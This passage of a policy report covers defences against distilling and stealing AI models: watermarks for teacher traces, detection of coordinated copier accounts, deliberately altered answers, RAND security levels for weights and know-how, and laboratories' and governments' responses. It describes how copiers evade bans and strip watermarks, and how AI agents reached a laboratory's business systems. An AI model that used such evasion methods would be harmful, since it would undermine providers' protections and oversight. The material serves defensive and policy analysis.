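Ma and colleagues compared several watermarks, including their own, which doesn't rely on token counts. It arbitrarily pairs a trigger with a target phrase in 10% of the teacher's traces, and the provider later checks whether a suspect model responds to the trigger with the target. Each cell for a student gives the detection rate after 20 test questions, followed by the false-alarm rate for the same model without distillation.

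| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Llama 8B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | – | – |
| Chosen synonyms | 89% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Hidden wave in the probabilities | 69% | 6% / 16% | 4% / 13% | 8% / 7% |
| Favoured tokens | 71% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% | 88% / 0% |
| Message inserted directly | 89% | 100% / 2% | 52% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Association written in by a model | 91% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

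The synonym test is useless as evidence because it flags every model. The favoured-token watermark showed up only in the Qwen student, perhaps because it splits text into tokens the same way as the teacher, which is also based on Qwen. Twenty questions may also be too few for a method that depends on counting. The planted association did best, but each false-alarm rate comes from 100 trials, so even zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The trials also used the students' own base models, so they don't measure how often unrelated commercial models fail the test, which a company facing an accusation would want to know.

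Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing their mark, but it stayed detectable each time and the students became worse at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether watermarks survive trace inversion and the training that follows. A planted association should be easy to lose that way if it appears only in reasoning the copier never uses.

A positive test is good evidence that text from the marked model reached the suspect model's training data. It doesn't show who collected that text or whether they broke any rules. The suspect model's developer may have found it online or bought it from a data vendor. The mark could also have passed through an intermediate model. The test also doesn't measure how much capability the suspect model gained, since a student model can pick up a trigger phrase from a set of traces that taught it almost nothing else.

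### Limiting who can collect outputs

Limits on access are meant to stop copiers from getting outputs at all. A cap on each account does little against a large campaign. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a programmer with a coding agent could easily use in a few weeks.

Providers therefore look for accounts that act together. Anthropic says a single prompt from a copying campaign can look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. The company has built tools to detect such patterns and now checks more carefully who is behind educational, start-up and security-research accounts, which copiers had used most often. These measures are hard to enforce against resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the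 copiers' requests with those of other customers.

A campaign spread over several providers looks smaller to each of them, so Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. In April, the White House planned to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's laboratories.

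Javaheri and colleagues think detection across groups of requests is more promising than altering individual replies, but they note that it seems to work mostly in hindsight. It also suits huge campaigns better than small ones. Muennighoff and colleagues' whole collection took only about 59,000 queries. A collection of that size might never set off a volume alarm, but vetting customers could stop it if the vetting identified the buyer.

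### Altering answers for suspected copiers

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. A ban alerts the copier, who can then open another account, whereas training on altered responses wastes the copier's money and may damage its next model. Altering only suspected copiers' responses would also spare most customers the losses seen in the experiments. Li, Tan and colleagues point out that a provider could easily switch between an ordinary final layer and a defensive one.

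The alteration would have to be slight enough to pass inspection but still do harm. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already have sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning undid the effects of even those alterations that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 30%.

Flagging honest customers by mistake is the more serious problem. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 22,500 copiers and nearly 50,000 honest customers. If all accounts were equally active, more than two-thirds of the altered answers would go to honest customers.

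A customer whose account is closed knows it and can complain, but one who receives slightly worse code or a subtly flawed analysis may rely on it without noticing. Companies processing documents, academics building datasets, and evaluators running thousands of test questions are at greatest risk because, like copiers, they send many similar requests. A safety evaluation of a deliberately weakened model could badly underestimate what the normal model can do.

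Altering a model's answers can hurt bystanders even when the target is correctly identified. Moonshot allegedly passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, and altering those answers would have misled customers who probably didn't know Claude was involved.

Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It didn't say that Claude gives suspected copiers altered answers. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of the leaked Claude Code source, which found that Anthropic's API could silently add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the instructions in Claude Code sessions. They count this as a deployed defence of the same general kind. The fake tools would contaminate a copied transcript without necessarily making the model's answer worse for the user. Replacing reasoning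 with summaries is still the more common measure.

Outside researchers are mostly sceptical of altering outputs. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against a weak copier can be worse than none, because companies and regulators may rely on it and stop looking for something better. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a single reply can't be useful to a customer but useless to a copier, because a proof with missing steps is as unhelpful to a mathematician as to a copier. They make an exception for narrow fields such as hacking, where a provider can reasonably refuse most customers. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, which predates the advisory, Sokhansanj (2026) argued that policymakers should establish how much distillation adds to the threat before imposing new restrictions.

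### The cost to transparency

Savani and colleagues present their method partly as an alternative to secrecy. Providers who fear distillation have a reason to hide reasoning and token probabilities, so a trace that is safe to publish could let customers see more than they do now. This would help them if the published trace still explained the answer.

The existing defences often fail that test. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade traces on whether a reader could identify and check each step. Its grades agreed fairly well with a person's on 30 traces. Antidistillation sampling produced fewer high-scoring traces than the product of experts, which stayed much closer to the undefended teacher. Allouah and colleagues also found that rewriting traces can significantly reduce quality. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that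 teacher accuracy alone is too narrow a measure, because a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that nobody can use.

A fluent trace can mislead an auditor more than a garbled one. Li, Tan and colleagues' method adds extra doubts to the trace, which would make a model look less certain than it is. If another model has rewritten the trace, a researcher looking for signs of deception is partly studying the model that rewrote it. The provider can keep and monitor the originals, but outsiders then have to rely on the provider's account of what they contain.

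Summaries have the same weakness, though they aren't presented as the original. They can also protect customers by leaving out passwords and other private details that a model repeats in its reasoning. A provider could reduce the conflict by giving vetted auditors the unaltered traces, much as Anthropic let Claude 4 customers ask for full reasoning. Auditors would also need unaltered answers, or they couldn't tell whether they were testing the model that everyone else uses.

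## How laboratories classify and protect what is not weights

Altered answers and account checks protect what laboratories sell. Laboratories also hold material they never meant to release, such as training methods, records of their agents at work and the outputs of unreleased models. The best-known security scheme for AI laboratories covers only weights, and Anthropic's safety policy, which borrows from it, also focuses mostly on weights.

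### Five levels for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level to match each. According to a summary of the same name on the website of Irregular, a security company run by one of the co-authors, the report describes 38 distinct methods of attack.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, at most |
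|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

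RAND cautiously describes the top level as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard for AI data centres.

This approach suits weights because they form a file, which Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model. From level 2 upwards, weights stay on servers rather than laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack. A laboratory can also count the copies and watch for very large transfers, though neither precaution helps much to protect an idea short enough to email.

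### Levels for know-how

RAND extended the scheme to ideas in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It covers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, which other writers call algorithmic secrets. Its definition includes model designs, training recipes, data-cleaning methods and scaffolds, but excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge already public.

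Toner told the Senate that an algorithmic secret is often only a few sentences long, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers. Thieves have already taken material other than weights. In 2023, an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding took confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, and in January 2026 became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories.

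RAND gives a rough idea of the value of know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a reduction by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(12/8)) each year. At that average rate, a rival that obtained a year of another laboratory's private improvements could get the same results with roughly a third of the computing power.

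A rival that learned a lab's training techniques would still need chips, data and capable engineers, and its advantage would last only until others found the same techniques. But a better training method improves every later model, while stolen weights and collected outputs come from models that are soon outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think some insights are strategically more valuable than any single model.

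Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. Two more affect its value to a thief: how easily it transfers to other systems and how long it stays useful. A valuable insight can still be easy to steal. For example, the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, would have been simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

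As with weights, each level of protection should stop the attackers in the matching class:

| Level | Examples of what it adds for know-how |
|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection, and monitoring of important devices |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Sensitivity labels, formal compartments, an insider-threat programme, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere, screening at exits |
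| 5 | Work only in isolated facilities, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

These measures are in addition to those for weights, and a laboratory might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden. Level 3 noticeably constrains daily work, and the top two levels would change how a laboratory operates.

The levels are based mostly on the judgement of 20 experts rather than on tests of which measures work. The experts agreed on the basics and the danger from insiders, but disagreed about measures such as soundproofing. People from intelligence agencies mostly considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money.

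The scheme also leaves the main decision, which insights deserve which level, to each laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to match protections to types of insight, because one training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in several people's memories. Their definition would also miss many sensitive records, such as an agent's transcript describing a flaw in someone else's software. The flaw could be very dangerous, but knowing about it wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

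### What Anthropic's policy covers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that calls for stronger security as models become more capable (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Anthropic's framework focuses strongly on weights.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends that developers of sufficiently dangerous models make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through the developer's products or "via theft of model weights". For models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research, Anthropic thinks this probably requires security close to RAND's level 4. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet them unilaterally. The security goal in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level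 3 Protections* (2025) was also to keep others from obtaining weights.

Anthropic's policy does mention several other artefacts, but mostly for reasons other than theft:

| Artefact | RAND's 2026 levels for know-how | Anthropic's 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Covered | A reason to redact public reports |
| Scaffolds | Covered | No separate security goal |
| Internal transcripts | Covered if they reveal a technique | Central logs, kept for monitoring |
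| Unreleased models' outputs | Covered if they reveal a technique | No separate security goal |
| Evaluation records | Covered if they reveal a technique | Results go into risk reports, with redactions for the public |

Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it collects logs of all critical AI development in one place and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This should help to catch thieves, but it would also create an archive of experiments, failures and agents' work that a thief would very much want. The archive needs at least as much protection as its most sensitive record, but the policy doesn't specify a level of protection for it.

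A company may do more than its safety policy says. In 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to restrict access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run), monitor access to "high value IP" and sweep its offices for listening devices. But in May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The current policy covers insiders again at the threshold for automated AI research. The planned logs should help expose them, and Anthropic recommends that even an employee with the fullest access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe.

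### Two incidents in October 2026

On October 9, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. In November, the Chinese outlet Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

The weights were safe because they contain far more data than people could speak in a meeting. An hour of talk contains about 9,000 words, or 50 kilobytes of text, while a large model's weights take up terabytes, tens of millions of times more. But executives might spend that hour discussing which research direction had worked, what an unreleased model could do, when it would launch, or where security was weak. A competitor could use knowledge of the successful research direction for years, while an attacker might care more about the security weaknesses.

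Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six methods of attack on know-how, including surveillance inside the building. Sweeps for hidden devices address this surveillance directly. Dividing research into compartments would help less, because executives are the most likely to know about several compartments.

In the same month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken its bug-bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026).

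Internal messages could matter most, as they did in the 2023 attack on OpenAI, though that depends on which messages the agents could read. Salary records show which employees a company values and might help someone choose whom to recruit or bribe. Customer details could help an attacker impersonate a trusted customer. None of these would directly transfer a model's capabilities, but each could help someone get closer to material that would.

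The speed of the intrusion also raises a problem for RAND's levels, which describe attackers by their numbers, time and money. The intrusion took twelve hours, less than the several days that RAND allows a lone amateur. Cathedral is a professional firm, so this doesn't show that an amateur could have done the same. But if AI agents can do much of the work of skilled people, a small group could soon mount an operation that RAND assigned to a much larger group. A laboratory would then need stronger protection to stay at the same level.

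### What governments have done

American policy has dealt with outputs more directly than with other leaks. NSTM-4, the April 23 memorandum in which the White House accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models, also set out what the government would do. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to the companies' complaints. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes its four commitments:

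1. Tell American companies who is trying to distil their models on a large scale and how.
2. Help companies coordinate their defences.
3. Develop best practices with industry for detecting and stopping these campaigns.
4. Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memorandum imposes no penalties. Companies also found it hard to coordinate because they were unsure how much they could tell competitors without breaching antitrust law. Just Security argues that narrow sharing would probably be lawful, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back until regulators say so.

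The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced the day before the memorandum, would go further. It would give the government 180 days to identify both the foreign organisations that had extracted capabilities from American models and the networks that had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish a list and decide whether to add the organisations to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The president could also freeze their property.

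The required assessment might be as useful as the penalties, because it would cover distillation's role in each laboratory's development, a role that company disclosures have left unclear. However, sanctions could also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and cloud providers would have to check their customers more carefully.

The bill had not become law by November 15, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

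The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, covers more kinds of leak than NSTM-4. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI, including against distillation. The help may include threat intelligence, staff vetting, simulated attacks and better protection for data centres. Staff vetting and physical security would protect better against a hidden recorder than anything in NSTM-4.

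Controls on chips can reduce the value of a leak even when they don't prevent it, because anyone who steals traces or a training recipe needs computing power to use them. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

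The law on training a model with another model's outputs is unsettled. The clearest legal claim is breach of contract, because the American companies' terms forbid customers to build competing models with their models' outputs. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have accepted the terms.

Toner adds that distillation could count as taking trade secrets by improper means, to the extent that it recreates a competitor's training data. A provider would probably struggle to call an answer a secret after selling it to a customer. It would have a better case if someone used a security flaw to extract reasoning that the provider had deliberately hidden.

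A good law would also have to distinguish distillation itself from misconduct. Hansen defines distillation as a process that uses false accounts, but laboratories routinely distil their own models, and academics use the outputs of commercial ones. Toner notes that people largely accept the academic work as long as the researchers aren't building a competitor.

### Sorting artefacts by what a leak would pass on

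No published scheme described here sorts answers, traces, transcripts and scaffolds by how much a thief would gain from stealing each. The criteria below are inferred from the leakage experiments and are not an established standard.

1. How much ability does the artefact pass on?
2. How many copies or examples does the recipient need?
3. What must the recipient already have, such as a strong base model, computing power or expertise?
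4. Can the laboratory revoke access, or make the artefact useless after a leak?
5. What does it add to public models and public material?
6. What would secrecy cost customers, researchers and the laboratory itself?

Toh and Jain propose classifying AI systems by the highest rating on any of their criteria. That would work badly for artefacts, because a very good scaffold that adds nothing to a public one needs little protection, however easily a thief could use it. The expected harm is closer to the ability gained beyond what is public, multiplied by the chance that the recipient can use it. The laboratory can then weigh that harm against the drawbacks of secrecy.

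| | One public answer | A million reasoning traces | Internal transcript describing an unpatched flaw | A scaffold's source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability passed on | Almost none | Large for a weak student, uncertain for a strong one | The means for a specific attack | Often small |
| Number needed | Usually thousands | The set, or a good selection from it | One | One |
| Recipient needs | A base model and computing power | A base model and more computing power | Skill to exploit the flaw | A capable model |
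| Can be revoked | No | Only further collection | No, but a patch removes most of the danger | No |
| Adds to what is public | Almost nothing | Depends on the model's lead | Potentially a great deal | Little in coding, perhaps more elsewhere |
| Cost of secrecy | The whole product | Moderate | Low at first, high if it delays a patch | Low to moderate |
| Suggested protection | None for a single answer | Tight control of bulk copies | Named people only until the patch | Ordinary commercial secrecy |

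The provider should look for customers collecting answers in bulk rather than classify each answer. If a single answer contains dangerous instructions or an important discovery, however, the provider should protect it according to its content.

Reasoning traces are harder to classify, because nobody has measured how much a million traces from the best private model would help a rival that already has a strong open-weight teacher model.

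Laboratories should therefore consider a set's age and origin when deciding how strongly to protect it. Traces from a public model lose much of their value once open-weight models catch up a few months later. Traces from an unreleased model may be better than anything outsiders can obtain, so laboratories should protect them more strongly and set a date to review that protection.

Alarms designed to detect weight theft might miss the theft of traces. A million traces of 8,000 tokens each, at four characters per token, take up about 32 gigabytes. That is roughly 1% of the size of a three-terabyte model and would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

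The transcript with the unpatched flaw could be the most urgent of the four to protect, even though it may contain fewer words than a single long reasoning trace. Training a student model on it would achieve almost nothing, but a skilled attacker could start work on the flaw at once. Once the transcript leaks, the laboratory can't get it back, but a patch for the flaw protects everyone who installs it.

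The laboratory should therefore keep the flaw secret only for as long as the repair takes, and must still tell the software's maintainers about it. Others may also find the same flaw, as happened when AISLE and Anthropic both reported one in OpenSSL. Once most users have installed the patch, the laboratory can usually release the details.

The exposure of Claude Code is the closest real case of a scaffold leak, and comparisons with free alternatives suggest that competitors probably gained little from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may need particular attention because it lets small teams get more out of public models cheaply. That concern is stronger for a specialised system, such as one that finds serious software flaws, if no public version works nearly as well. A laboratory can measure the gap by running the same model in its own scaffold and in the best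 public one.

### The case against wider secrecy

Extending secrecy beyond weights could do considerable harm. Some of the strongest evidence about leaks comes from outsiders who studied commercial models and then warned the companies. Carlini and colleagues prompted OpenAI and Google to change their APIs, and Panfilov and colleagues found the flaw that exposed hidden reasoning. Providers that restrict such research may learn about their weaknesses later, from someone less willing to help.

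Evaluators need more than published scores to judge whether a model is dangerous. They may have to read its reasoning, examine its failed attempts and try it in a better scaffold. A laboratory can give them this access without publishing everything. Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers its risk reports with almost no redactions and let them comment publicly, including on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. The reviewers must keep details such as a model's design and size confidential. Anthropic requires such a review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information, but its oversight trust can ask for one at other times.

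Toner warns companies against using intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She says governments and the public most need test results, the goals that developers train into their models, why developers think their precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is automating their research. Little of this overlaps with trade secrets. A laboratory can therefore classify parts of an evaluation record differently, publishing the score and method but restricting a transcript that contains a working attack.

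Secrecy also slows the laboratory's own work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for know-how than for weights, because protecting conversations and documents restricts what many people do every day. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent. Staff who must treat every prompt and log as highly sensitive may also take less care with the few that are.

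Some techniques do more good when competitors also have them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of how valuable a stolen method could be. A thief who got it before publication could have used it to make every later model more useful and better aligned with what people wanted. But if its inventors had kept it secret, other developers would have lacked one of the main early methods for making language models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.
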